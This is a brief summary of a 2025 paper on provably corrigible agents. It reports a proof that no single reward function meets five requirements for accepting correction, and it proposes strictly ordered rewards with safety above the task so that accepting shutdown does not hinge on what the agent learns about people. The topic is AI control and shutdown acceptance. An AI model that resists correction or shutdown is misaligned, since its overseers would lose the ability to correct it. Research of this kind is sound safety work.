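*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) drops the idea that deference should come from uncertainty. It proves that no single reward function can meet all five standard requirements for accepting correction in every situation of a broad class. It proposes several reward functions in a strict order, with safety above the task, so that the agent considers the task only after the safety rewards have determined what it may do. Whether the agent accepts being switched off would then not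 depend on how much it has learned about the person. Someone still has to write the safety rewards correctly, but that is probably easier than exactly modeling everything a person wants.
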